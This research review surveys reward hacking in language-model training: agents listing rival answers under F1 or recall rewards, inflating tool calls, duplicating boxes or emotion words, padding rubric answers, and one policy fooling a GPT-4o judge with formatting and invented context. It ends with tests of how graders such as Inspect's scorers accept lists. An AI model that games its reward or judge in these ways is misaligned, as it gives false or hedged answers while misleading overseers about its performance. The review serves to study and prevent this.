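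A small amount of listing remains possible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. Agents trained with F1+ earned 0.022 to 0.024 more partial credit than agents trained on exact match. Two-item lists that contained the reference would produce that difference if they made up 3% to 4% of answers. Near misses, such as a fuller version of a name, could also produce it, and an agent that answers more often has more near misses.

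The collapse shows the risk of predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward formula. F1 gives 0 to a missing answer and never gives less than 0 to a wrong one, so the reward contains no incentive to stay silent, but the agents drifted into silence anyway. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did too little to make the agent answer, and say that silence let it avoid complex reasoning. Training can also fail to produce a habit that the reward does favour.

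A later experiment led to the opposite conclusion about F1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards, which were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that share no words with the reference. They did three runs per reward with different random seeds and tested every checkpoint on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks.

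After 180 steps, the longest training time common to all nine runs, the exact-match reward gave the worst results for every seed, even when the test was exact match. The best run reached an average exact match of 0.352, up from 0.092 before training. Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the absolute scores, but they did so for all three rewards.

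They had reason to expect a difference, because a weak model rarely matches the reference exactly. Under exact match, many groups of responses therefore get only zeros, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If each response had a 9.2% chance of success, 62% of groups of five would contain no success at all. F1 can still rank the failures, because some share a word or two with the reference. This partial credit helps a weak model start learning, but a list of answers can earn it too.

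Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Xu and colleagues used larger models, other training questions, and PPO. PPO compares each response with a learned estimate of the expected reward, so it doesn't depend on variety within a group of responses. Jayadas and colleagues think the deciding factor is whether the agent stops answering. Their runs with plain F1 never collapsed in this way, even without a penalty or floor to prevent it. They also cite an earlier single-seed comparison on a 7B model that favoured F1. They leave open what causes the collapse.

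Neither result suggests that F1 training made these agents list answers habitually. In both studies, some form of F1 training gave the best score under strict exact match. This is only indirect evidence, because a model that listed answers only on questions it would otherwise get wrong would score just as well on exact match, and those are the questions where listing raises the F1 reward most.

Jayadas and colleagues also score each response by whether its final answer contains a reference answer. Subtracting the exact-match score from this containment score gives the share of answers that include a reference along with something else. That share includes every list that contains the reference, as well as full sentences and harmless extra detail, so it is an upper limit on how often such lists occur. Reading a sample of those answers would give an estimate of how often they do.

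### Credit for naming entities along the way

Some developers also reward the reasoning that leads to an answer, by checking whether it mentions the right people, places or things. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions from very long documents and don't search for themselves. To build the documents, the researchers had a search agent look for the answers, then mixed the pages it found with the passages that contained the evidence, up to about 128,000 tokens per question.

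Each question requires a chain of eight steps, and the dataset stores the entities along that chain. A language model's judgment of whether the final answer was right made up 0.7 of the reward. The other 0.3 came from the rubric reward, the share of stored entities that appeared anywhere in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. The rubric reward measures recall, so it has the familiar weakness that mentioning a wrong entity doesn't lower it. A response could earn all of it by naming every entity in the documents.

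To prevent this, Lin and colleagues gave rubric credit only to responses with a correct final answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with this restriction, without it, and with no rubric reward.

| Training | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Correctness only | 53.7 |
| Rubric credit for all responses | 57.1 |
| Rubric credit for correct responses only | 59.0 |

Giving rubric credit to wrong answers as well as right ones lowered scores by 1.9 points on average. Most of the loss was on two benchmarks, and on a third, crediting every response raised the score by 1.4 points. AA-LCR has 100 questions, so the fall there from 41.8 to 37.0 amounts to about five questions. Giving rubric credit to every response still worked better than giving none.

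Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to credit for wrong answers, which they say biased the policy towards listing entities that resembled the stored ones. This mechanism is plausible. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, and one mentions two of the stored entities while the others mention none. If only correct answers can earn rubric credit, all eight earn 0 and the policy learns nothing. Without that restriction, the response with two mentions earns the full rubric credit of 0.3, because each response's share of entities is divided by the highest share in the group. GRPO then rescales the rewards, so this response is reinforced as strongly as if it had been the only correct one. On such questions, training rewards only naming entities.

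But the training curves don't show successful listing. Throughout training, the unrestricted version had lower rubric and correctness rewards than the restricted one. A policy that was getting better at naming the stored entities should have had a higher rubric reward. The unrestricted version may have named lookalikes that earned nothing, though it's hard to see why training would reinforce that.

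Lin and colleagues point out that the unrestricted version nevertheless ended with a higher combined reward. This would happen even if behaviour didn't change, because the unrestricted rule gives credit to responses that the restricted rule scores as 0. If 40% of responses were correct and the average rubric score were 0.5 for right and wrong responses alike, the same responses would average 0.34 under the restricted rule and 0.43 under the unrestricted one. The researchers measured the drop in benchmark scores, but enumeration is their interpretation of it.

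In the restricted version, correct responses still earned more for mentioning more entities, and responses grew until, around step 120, many hit the limit of 32,000 tokens before reaching an answer. Those earned nothing, and the policy then began producing shorter responses. Lin and colleagues regard the longer responses as more deliberate reasoning, and they print one in which the model names seven stored entities in order and adds none from outside the chain. A single example can't show how typical that was. Raising the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 57.1, which they suggest may reflect a bias towards mentioning entities as a shortcut.

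The entities in this rubric are steps towards an answer, so a response that names many of them is not hedging between answers in the usual sense. A separate judge still had to accept the final answer. LongTraceRL is relevant to listing mainly because it applies the same kind of recall reward to a different part of the response.

Replacing string matching with a language model doesn't necessarily fix the problem with this kind of reward. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) describes a search agent that earned credit for mentioning the right entities in its thoughts. In preliminary experiments, a language model judged whether the entities were there. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with phrases that sounded relevant but didn't include the correct entities, and the grader mistakenly gave it partial credit. Exact string matching would have given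 these phrases no credit, and the researchers chose it partly for that reason and partly because it was faster. They counted only entities in the agent's own thoughts, so the agent couldn't earn credit just by retrieving a page that contained them, but it could still do so by copying every name from the page into its thoughts.

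## Does the same drift appear when the output is a set of labels, boxes or tool calls?

The studies of search agents don't report how often agents listed several answers. Counting is easier when a task requires several outputs, such as boxes around the objects in a photograph or calls to software tools. The reference for these tasks is a set, and a reward can measure recall, the share of reference items that the response includes. If the reward does not also measure precision, extra items don't lower it, just as extra words don't lower token recall. In several such tasks, models learned to produce far more items than they needed, without being told to.

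### Tool calls

The clearest case comes from *One Policy Is Enough*, in which Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions by calling tools. For example, one tool looks up a compound's identifier, and another uses the identifier to find the compound's molecular weight. Each question has a reference chain of two to six calls, averaging 3.15.

In one set of experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B was trained with GRPO for 100 steps, and only the reward changed between runs. One reward was recall, the share of reference calls that the model made with the right tool and the right arguments. Another was the F1 of the same calls, which also takes precision into account. The table shows how well the model's choice of tools matched the reference on 200 test questions.

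| Training reward | Precision | Recall | Tool F1 | Calls per question | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 85.09 | 86.17 | 85.62 | – | – |
| Recall | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 | 18.33 | 97% |
| F1 | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 | 3.06 | 0% |

Training on recall raised recall by 12 points and cut precision from 85% to 20%. In nearly every run, the model used up its budget without answering the question. It wasn't penalized for this, because the reward didn't depend on the answer. The prompt included instructions to work one step at a time and finish with a complete answer, so the reward caused this behavior.

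Dariani and colleagues say that adding precision raises Tool F1 from 32.82 to 95.38. The 95.38 comes from a reward that checks tool names but not arguments. The like-for-like figure is 92.11, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Half of the calls under the recall reward repeated a tool that the model had already used. Calling the same tool again with different arguments gave the model another chance to match the reference. Repeats made up just 0.6% of calls under an F1 reward based only on the set of tool names, which did not penalize repeats but could not reward them either. Extra items seem to become common when they might raise the reward, and the lack of a penalty does not seem to be enough.

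*ASTRA* (2026) reports a similar experiment with general tool use, in which the reward depends on how many sub-tasks the agent solves. When the agent was rewarded for recall alone, the number of turns per run rose sharply until training broke down. When it was rewarded for precision alone, it made far fewer calls, as expected when one successful call is enough for a perfect score. Training on F1 was stable.

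*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) kept a recall reward and added a penalty for tool calls beyond a budget that grows with task complexity. Without the penalty, the model's aggregate score on three benchmarks was about 9 points lower.

### Boxes around objects

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found over-listing in object detection, even though their reward measured precision. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images, to draw labelled boxes around the objects named in a prompt. Each prompt also named objects that might not be in the picture. The reward was average precision (AP), a standard measure for object detection.

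To calculate average precision (AP) for one object category, a program goes through the predicted boxes in order of confidence. Whenever it reaches a box that matches a reference box, it records the precision so far. AP is roughly the average of these figures, with zero for each reference box that the model missed. Wrong and duplicate boxes therefore lower AP only if they come before a match. With a single reference box, AP is one divided by the rank of the first match, the same rule that TREC's early question-answering track used.

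A second gap arises when the program averages AP over categories (mean AP, or mAP). The standard program for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, skips any category that has no reference box in the image. Suppose the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles, and the picture shows one dog. A response that boxes the dog correctly but also invents a cat and a bicycle scores 1, the same as a response that boxes only the dog. Since the model can't be sure which objects are missing, it scores best by predicting all the requested objects.

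Shen and colleagues' remedy, called odLength, multiplies mAP by

min(1, number of reference boxes / number of predicted boxes).

The response with the invented cat and bicycle now earns one third. The next table compares the rewards on a filtered version of COCO and on OVDEval, a harder benchmark whose metric corrects for inflated AP scores. AP50 is AP with a lenient standard for how much two boxes must overlap.

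| Training reward | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| mAP with odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Both plain AP rewards left the model worse than before training. Even recall fell slightly, so the habit that paid in training didn't help the model find more objects in the test. (The paper's tables give a precision of 67.34 for odLength, while its text gives 57.57, but either figure is the highest in the column.)

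The evidence for over-listing itself is less direct. Shen and colleagues plot output length, which grew dramatically under AP50 and stayed short under odLength. It grew most when they removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They also print a response full of duplicate boxes, some correct and some wrong, that still earned a high reward. They don't count the boxes or measure how much of the extra length came from duplicates and how much from invented objects.

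They also trained the model to find the one object that a sentence describes. For this task, the grader extracts a single box and scores its overlap with the reference. They used no length penalty and report no reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning can reduce, rather than increase, the number of extra boxes a detector produces. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only on examples repeated boxes much more often than models also trained with GRPO. GRPO also discouraged large boxes drawn around a whole group of objects, which are similar to vague answers. These boxes made up only 3.5% of the GRPO-trained model's predictions.

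In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), responses with near-duplicate boxes scored lower than others in their group, so training made them less likely. Training also reduced responses that stopped early and missed large parts of the scene.

### Emotion words

In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, with no limit on the number of words. The reward merges words with similar meanings using five "emotion wheels", charts that group specific emotions under broader ones. It then calculates the F1 score between the predicted and reference groups for each wheel and averages the results. During training, the model's answers contained more and more emotion words.

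Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while each extra word may match the reference. But a word from a new group lowers precision, and so F1, if that group isn't in the reference. A word from a group already named doesn't change the score.

Two features of the reward could still favour longer answers. The five wheels group emotions differently, so a word that adds nothing under one wheel may match the reference under another. F1 also rewards some uncertain guesses. At the model's typical score of about 0.68, adding an emotion helps if its chance of being right is more than half that, or roughly one in three.

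To shorten the answers, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the number of predicted words, n, exceeded the number of reference words, m. They tried three formulas. The test scores below come from *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same system.

| Penalty | Formula when n > m | 2 reference words, 6 predicted | 1 reference word, 3 predicted | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs |
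|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | – |
| P1 | 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| P2 | m/n | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| P3 | log m / log n | 0.39 | 0 | 68.05 | 68.00 |

P2 is the same factor as odLength. Lian and colleagues describe the penalties as getting looser from P1 to P3, which is true of the example with two reference words. With only one reference word, P1 and P2 both become 1/n, but P3 becomes zero because log 1 = 0, so naming even one extra emotion reduces the reward to zero.

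Both papers report that all three penalties stopped the overlong answers, though neither gives word counts. P1 also caused what they call reward degradation, so they favor P2 or P3. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised the score by almost 6 points, from 62.52. Adding a penalty lowered it by 0.3 to 0.8 points in single runs, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extra words.

The penalty may not have removed the habit completely. On four tests of whether a clip's sentiment is positive or negative, the trained model scored about 1.3 points lower on average than the model without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming nuanced emotions where a simple label would have been enough. The trained model appears to be the one trained with P3, since it has the same score of 68.05 on emotion words.

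### Critiques matched by a language model

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe over-listing when the output is ordinary prose. They trained models to compare two responses, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward came from a language model that compared these critiques with ones written by people.

At first, the reward was the share of human critiques that the model had also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The reward was then changed to F1, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and it chose the better response less often. The language model comparing the critiques was then told to check for repetition first.

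Repetition can raise F1 if the grader counts each copy as a match. Suppose the person made two critiques and the model made three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, below the 0.5 that Wang and colleagues required for credit. If the model repeats the matching critique three more times, precision becomes 4/6 and F1 rises to 0.57. Another possible cause of the repetition is the second model, which they had trained to predict this reward where no human critiques were available. They don't report how often critiques were repeated or which grader caused it.

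Recall had looked like the best choice before training. Wang and colleagues tested several measures on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. Recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader was the most accurate and classified 46 correctly, while F1 classified 42 correctly. A measure can therefore do well on ordinary outputs and still fail once a model is trained against it.

### What carries over to questions with one answer

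These experiments show that a model can learn to over-list in training without being told to, and the chemistry study supports this with counts. The rewards closely resemble those used for search agents. For example, MaskSearch's token recall is the same rule that Dariani and colleagues used for tool calls, applied to words.

Eight responses to the same photograph will often contain different numbers of boxes, so GRPO can favour the responses with more boxes from the start. On a question with one answer, all eight responses may give a single name, in which case training has no list to reinforce. Drift towards lists may therefore be slower or rarer on such questions.

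The remedies carry over in a simpler form. With one reference answer, odLength and P2 reduce to giving a list of k answers 1/k of the credit, and GRPO's rescaling can undermine them in the same way. The grader also has to count the answers in a response. Boxes and tool calls are already separate items, but the grader has to read "Titan IIIE or Saturn V" to tell that it names two rockets.

When the expected output is a set, some extra items are legitimate. A person in a video can be both surprised and angry, even if the annotator recorded only one emotion. Dariani and colleagues' model sometimes made a call with a mistyped argument, read the error message and tried again correctly. Their F1 reward counts the failed call as an extra, although recovering from the error is useful. Designers of such rewards therefore have to discourage extra items without forbidding them. When a question has only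 one right answer, a grader can refuse credit to any list that doesn't commit to one, because no correct response needs several answers.

Extra items in a set also differ from answers joined by "or", which leave the choice to the reader. Each extra box asserts that an object is there, as if the model had answered "Titan IIIE and Saturn V", so a model that learns to add boxes is making more false claims.

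## Do models trained against language-model judges drift toward hedging?

There is less evidence that models learn to list or hedge when trained against language-model judges than when trained on word-overlap rewards. No known study counts how often models list rival answers during training against a language-model judge. One study reports that hedging language increased during training, and another found that a policy hedged about twice as much without a penalty for hedging. Wu and colleagues, who replaced token recall with a judge's verdict, don't report whether their search agents stopped listing answers.

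### A policy that passed the SimpleQA grader with wrong answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an anomaly in training runs meant to teach models to abstain on unanswerable questions. Su trained four models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with GRPO, each under four mixes of rewards. Twelve of the 16 runs included questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o graded the answers using SimpleQA's original prompt, which has rules on hedging. A grade of CORRECT earned a reward of 1, and the other two grades earned 0.

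One run, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA questions, behaved unlike the others. Su also tracked the model's accuracy on SimpleQA. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked around 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct. Over the next few hundred steps, that figure rose to about 95%. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to about 95%.

Su then took responses to 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training and checked whether each contained the reference or its significant words.

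| Model | Contains the reference | Judged correct | Share of accepted responses without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The model had not learned more answers. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the responses judged correct, but the table shows it is a share of all responses.) Su doesn't explain why the figure is 31.3% in this sample when the training curve reached about 95%.

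The percentages for the unusual run correspond to 47 accepted responses, 40 of which lacked the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted only one of the 138 responses that lacked it before the policy was trained, and 40 of 140 afterward. The judge and its prompt were the same, so a judge's low error rate on ordinary responses can be a poor guide to its error rate on responses from a policy trained against it.

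Lists containing the reference answer can explain at most seven of the 47 accepted responses, and at most 20 of 76 on HotpotQA. The clearest change was in format. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The responses were also longer, with bold text, bullet points and labels such as "Final Answer".

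Su doesn't report how many responses named several candidates, so some of the accepted responses may have been lists of wrong answers. But listing normally wins credit because one of the items matches the reference, and most of these responses contained no match.

Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times to test whether the judge was inconsistent. It accepted 32.0% to 34.0% of the SimpleQA responses each time and gave 95% to 97% of individual responses the same grade in all five rounds. Chance therefore doesn't explain the high score, and regrading the responses to look for disagreement would have missed most of the errors.

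Su also asked a language model to add headings and bullet points to each response without changing its answer, then had GPT-4o grade the new version. The table shows the percentage judged correct.

| Responses from Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
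| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured formatting and that the unusual model had already gained nearly all it could from such formatting. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation. The fourth does not, because reformatting by GPT-4o raised the model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the other models' scores.

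The test may also be flawed because the reformatting models may have corrected some answers despite their instructions. GPT-4o can answer 38.2% of SimpleQA itself, and GPT-5, a stronger model, produced larger gains for the ordinary responses. Su doesn't report how many reformatted responses contained the reference, which would show whether this happened. Even if the answers stayed the same, headings alone may not explain a score of 31.3%, because formatting brought the untrained model's responses to only 17% to 20%. The invented context may have helped too.

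After this run, Su replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the reference. Su has since trained many more configurations and seen no further reward hacking. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because Su also lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0 and reduced the grades from three to two, and doesn't report repeating the original run with the new judge.

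The old judge had also led to visible hacking in only one of the 12 runs that used it. At that rate, there was about an 18% chance that 20 more runs with the old judge would all look normal. Su doesn't say how many runs followed. The new prompt has no rule about hedges or lists, so its record doesn't show how to handle them either.

Su's case shows that a policy can learn to pass an answer matcher without being told to, but it is a single run, and the policy mainly used a method other than listing. The SimpleQA prompt's rules may have made lists unrewarding, or the policy may have written too few for training to reinforce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a policy tends to first exploit the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already produces such responses and how often the judge accepts them. So if a policy rarely writes lists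 to begin with, training may not make them common even when the judge accepts most of them.

### A penalty for hedging in image captions

A policy writing a long image caption has many chances to hedge. If it can't tell whether an awning is red or orange, it can write "a red or orange awning" to avoid committing to the wrong colour. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) introduces a reward for captions that penalises repeated hedging of this kind.

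The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from examples to write long captions. Gemini 3 Pro compared each new caption with a reference caption of the same image, listed the differences, and checked each one against the image. The researchers tested one version of the reward with and without the penalty. In that version, a caption earned 0.5 if its errors were as serious in total as those in the reference caption, and more if they were less serious.

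The judge's instructions already treat "A or B" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right, and allow it when the image is unclear. The penalty comes on top of this. It multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, number of hedges − number of free hedges)).

A caption gets one free hedge for every full 90 words, so a 250-word caption gets two. One hedge too many multiplies the reward by 0.905, and five too many multiply it by 0.607. A program counts the hedges by looking for four kinds of phrase:

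- expressions of doubt, such as "possibly", "seems" or "might be"
- approximations, such as "about", "roughly" or "some kind of"
- alternatives, such as "X or Y" or "either X or Y", when they concern objects, colours or numbers
- admissions of uncertainty, such as "hard to tell"

Only the alternatives resemble an uncommitted list. A filter is meant to exclude harmless uses of "or", such as "a poster advertising a film or concert". The program doesn't use the image, so it counts "a man or a woman" even when both are equally plausible. The free hedges leave some room for such honest doubt.

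The penalty weakens the incentive to hedge but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the judge finds five differences, the caption's reward is 0.5, and the judge accepts hedged claims. Avoiding one major error then adds 0.1 to the reward before the penalty is applied. Once the policy has used its unpenalized hedges, another hedge raises the expected reward only if the definite claim would be wrong more than 53% of the time. If two colours are equally likely, the policy therefore scores slightly higher on average by naming one. With three differences, each error lowers the reward more, and the threshold falls to 32%.

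The researchers trained the policy with and without the penalty. It used 0.89 hedges per 100 words with the penalty and 1.75 without it. In a 250-word caption, that is about 2.2 hedges instead of 4.4, so the penalised policy ended up close to its free allowance. Accuracy changed little. With the penalty, captions averaged 1.52 false claims instead of 1.60, and 0.80 missing facts instead of 0.76.

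This shows that the penalty reduced hedging, but not that the policy drifted toward hedging without it. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives no hedging rate for the model before reinforcement learning. The model had learned from captions written by Gemini, which may have contained many of the same phrases. The reported rate also combines all four kinds of phrase, so the number of "A or B" claims is unknown. The same phrase list defines both the penalty and the measurement, so hedging in other words would be neither penalized nor counted. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that such hedging remains possible.

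A policy can also avoid errors by leaving things out. When the researchers had the judge give each caption a single score from 0 to 10, captions became much shorter and missed more facts, even though the judge's instructions said to penalise strategic hedging.

### Hedging under rubric rewards

Many questions have no single reference answer. For these, developers often write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and a language model checks which criteria a response meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. If most criteria are met by including particular content, the reward works much like recall, because extra material can earn credit and seldom loses any.

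Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight in a sample of rubrics. Criteria that checked whether claims were true, or that something was absent, carried 8.6%. During training on medical and science questions, responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

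In one medical run with an accurate judge, three strong models chose the trained policy's responses over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. The trained responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues describe responses that make more claims, which is different from hedging because a response can add claims without expressing doubt.

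*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the incentive directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase raised it by about one. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points. A policy trained on this reward wrote answers four times as long as before. Mentioning many possible diagnoses could raise the reward in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test rival diagnoses.

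In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the only known measurement of hedging at two points in training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubric rewards, either on users' original open-ended questions or on narrower versions of them. With the original questions, responses grew 56%, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and contained 114% more hedging language.

Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the 114% is per response or per character, but hedging grew faster than length in either case. Hedging per character rose by about 37% if the figure is per response, and hedging per response more than tripled if it is per character. They interpret the change as padding that fitted the training rubrics without improving the answers. The fall in reward on held-out questions during training supports that interpretation.

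With the narrower questions, responses grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters and the held-out reward rose. Many of those questions also limited answer length, for example to two or three sentences, partly to prevent hedging through verbosity. Zhang and colleagues don't give a hedging figure for this version, so we don't know how narrowing the questions affected hedging. They also don't define hedging language or report how many responses listed rival answers. A long response to an open-ended question can contain many more qualifications without offering two answers to the same question.

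Researchers have also studied reward hacking by giving a judge a known bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested four bonuses, which rewarded certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They trained a small model with each bonus on two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. They suggest that in the other two, the model rarely produced the rewarded behaviour and so had little chance to discover the bonus. None of the bonuses rewarded hedging, but the same method could test one that did.

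A more hedged answer can be a better one. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a user who asks for a definitive statement that saffron tea treats mild depression. Before rubric training, the model overstated the evidence. Afterwards, it rejected the premise, separated the limited evidence from claims about treatment, and recommended involving a clinician. The rubric deducted 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and gave 8 for explaining that it may support mood but isn't enough on its own. A count of hedging phrases could rate the better answer as more hedged, even though it takes a clear position on what the evidence supports.

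## How can a grader and a training run be checked for credit given to lists?

No known study reports how often a standard grader accepts lists, so a benchmark builder or trainer has to measure it. A first estimate takes about 200 questions with a dozen written responses to each. During training, logging a few extra numbers can show whether the policy has started to list answers.

### Choosing what the grader reads

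A grader can read the whole response, the last boxed expression or a single answer field. Reading the whole response is riskiest when the grader gives credit for any text that contains the reference answer, because reasoning models often write out candidates and then reject them.

A separate answer field keeps out the reasoning and any retrieved text, but a model can still write "Titan IIIE or Saturn V" in the field. In mathematics, models usually put the final answer in a box, and many graders read only the last box. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) includes a function that does this for its training rewards. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, tells its extraction model to take the final box if there are several. If a model writes three boxes, only the last is graded. A model can still put two values in one box, and the result depends on how the grader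 compares them with the reference answer.

Whether a list gets credit can depend on the scorer. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models. According to its *Standard Scorers* page, the includes() scorer checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the output, while match() by default checks only whether the output ends with the reference. The code for includes(), printed in *Custom Scorers*, doesn't check where words begin and end, so a reference of "4" also matches "1994".

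Other Inspect scorers can let lists through in less obvious ways:

- pattern() extracts answers with a search pattern. If the pattern captures several values, one match is enough unless the developer sets match_all to true.
- model_graded_fact() asks a language model whether the output contains the fact in the reference. Read literally, a list does contain it.
- cascade() runs cheap scorers first and stops as soon as one returns a correct verdict. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* warns that this assumes the early scorers never accept a wrong answer. With includes() in first place, every list containing the reference passes before the language model sees it.

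Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used library for checking mathematical answers, tries its search patterns in order of priority. If one pattern matches several times, the library starts with the last match and returns the first one it can parse. So if a response gives two separate values in running text, only the last should count. The library's guide doesn't cover how it combines several boxed values. A developer should therefore test two boxes in both orders, and one box with two values, on the installed version.

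Math-Verify also accepts a chain of equations that leads to the reference number, such as "a + 2z = 2z + a = 101" for 101, so a chain with wrong values along the way is another useful test. The library does reject an inequality by default when the reference is an interval, because a model could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality it was asked to solve.

### What published verifier benchmarks leave out

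Several benchmarks measure how well graders judge responses against a reference, but high scores on them don't show that a grader rejects lists. Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench from the ordinary responses of 22 models, with one right and one wrong response to each of 1,000 questions. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't identify reward hacking. Under their grading prompt, the grader checks whether the final result agrees with the reference, but the prompt has no rule for responses that give competing answers.

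For the harder version, Yan and colleagues selected responses on which five language models split three to two, which excluded any list that all five accepted.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained small models to grade long responses. Under their prompt, if a response contains several answers, the grader checks whether later ones correct earlier ones and then judges the final answer. If the final answer is unclear, the grader marks the response incorrect. The human annotators also marked responses that never settled on an answer as incorrect.

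But the training and test responses came from ordinary models. Chen and colleagues added variations in option labels, mathematical notation and the wording of the final sentence, but not in the number of answers. They report accuracy above 95% and give no separate figure for lists. A grader could also misapply the rule to "Saturn V or Titan IIIE" by treating the last name as the final answer.

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the most suggestive figures. It puts a set of code checks in front of a language model. Each check can accept a response, reject it or abstain, and the language model decides only if they all abstain. One group of checks, for invalid or conflicting outputs, decided 207 benchmark cases and agreed with the benchmarks' labels on all of them. The language model alone got 38 of those cases wrong, an error rate of 18%, compared with 4.5% on the cases that the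 other checks decided.

Conflicting answers may therefore be unusually hard for language models to grade. But the group also includes invalid outputs, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the 207 cases were lists of rival answers. Some of their other checks return no grade when a response has several final values, so the grade then depends on the language model.

### Building a test set

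The table shows a full set of responses to the Uranus question, whose reference is "Titan IIIE". The last two columns show the results of applying the documented rules of Inspect's includes() and match().

| Response | Should it earn credit? | includes() | match() |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan IIIE | yes | yes | yes |
| Saturn V | no | no | no |
| Titan IIIE or Saturn V | no | yes | no |
| Saturn V or Titan IIIE | no | yes | yes |
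| Titan IIIE, Saturn V or Atlas-Centaur | no | yes | no |
| Saturn V, Atlas-Centaur or Titan IIIE | no | yes | yes |
| Titan IIIE, Saturn V, Atlas-Centaur, Saturn IB or Delta II | no | yes | no |
| Saturn V, Atlas-Centaur, Saturn IB, Delta II or Titan IIIE | no | yes | yes |
| Saturn V or Atlas-Centaur | no | no | no |
| Probably Titan IIIE, though it could have been Saturn V | yes | yes | no |
| Probably Saturn V, though it could have been Titan IIIE | no | yes | yes |
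| Titan IIIE. No, it was a Saturn V | no | yes | no |

The includes() scorer gets eight of the twelve cases wrong, and match() gets five wrong. If every list had put the reference first, match() would have appeared to reject them all. The reference alone and the hedge that commits to the correct answer test whether a grader accepts correct answers, since a grader that rejected everything would pass every test of lists.

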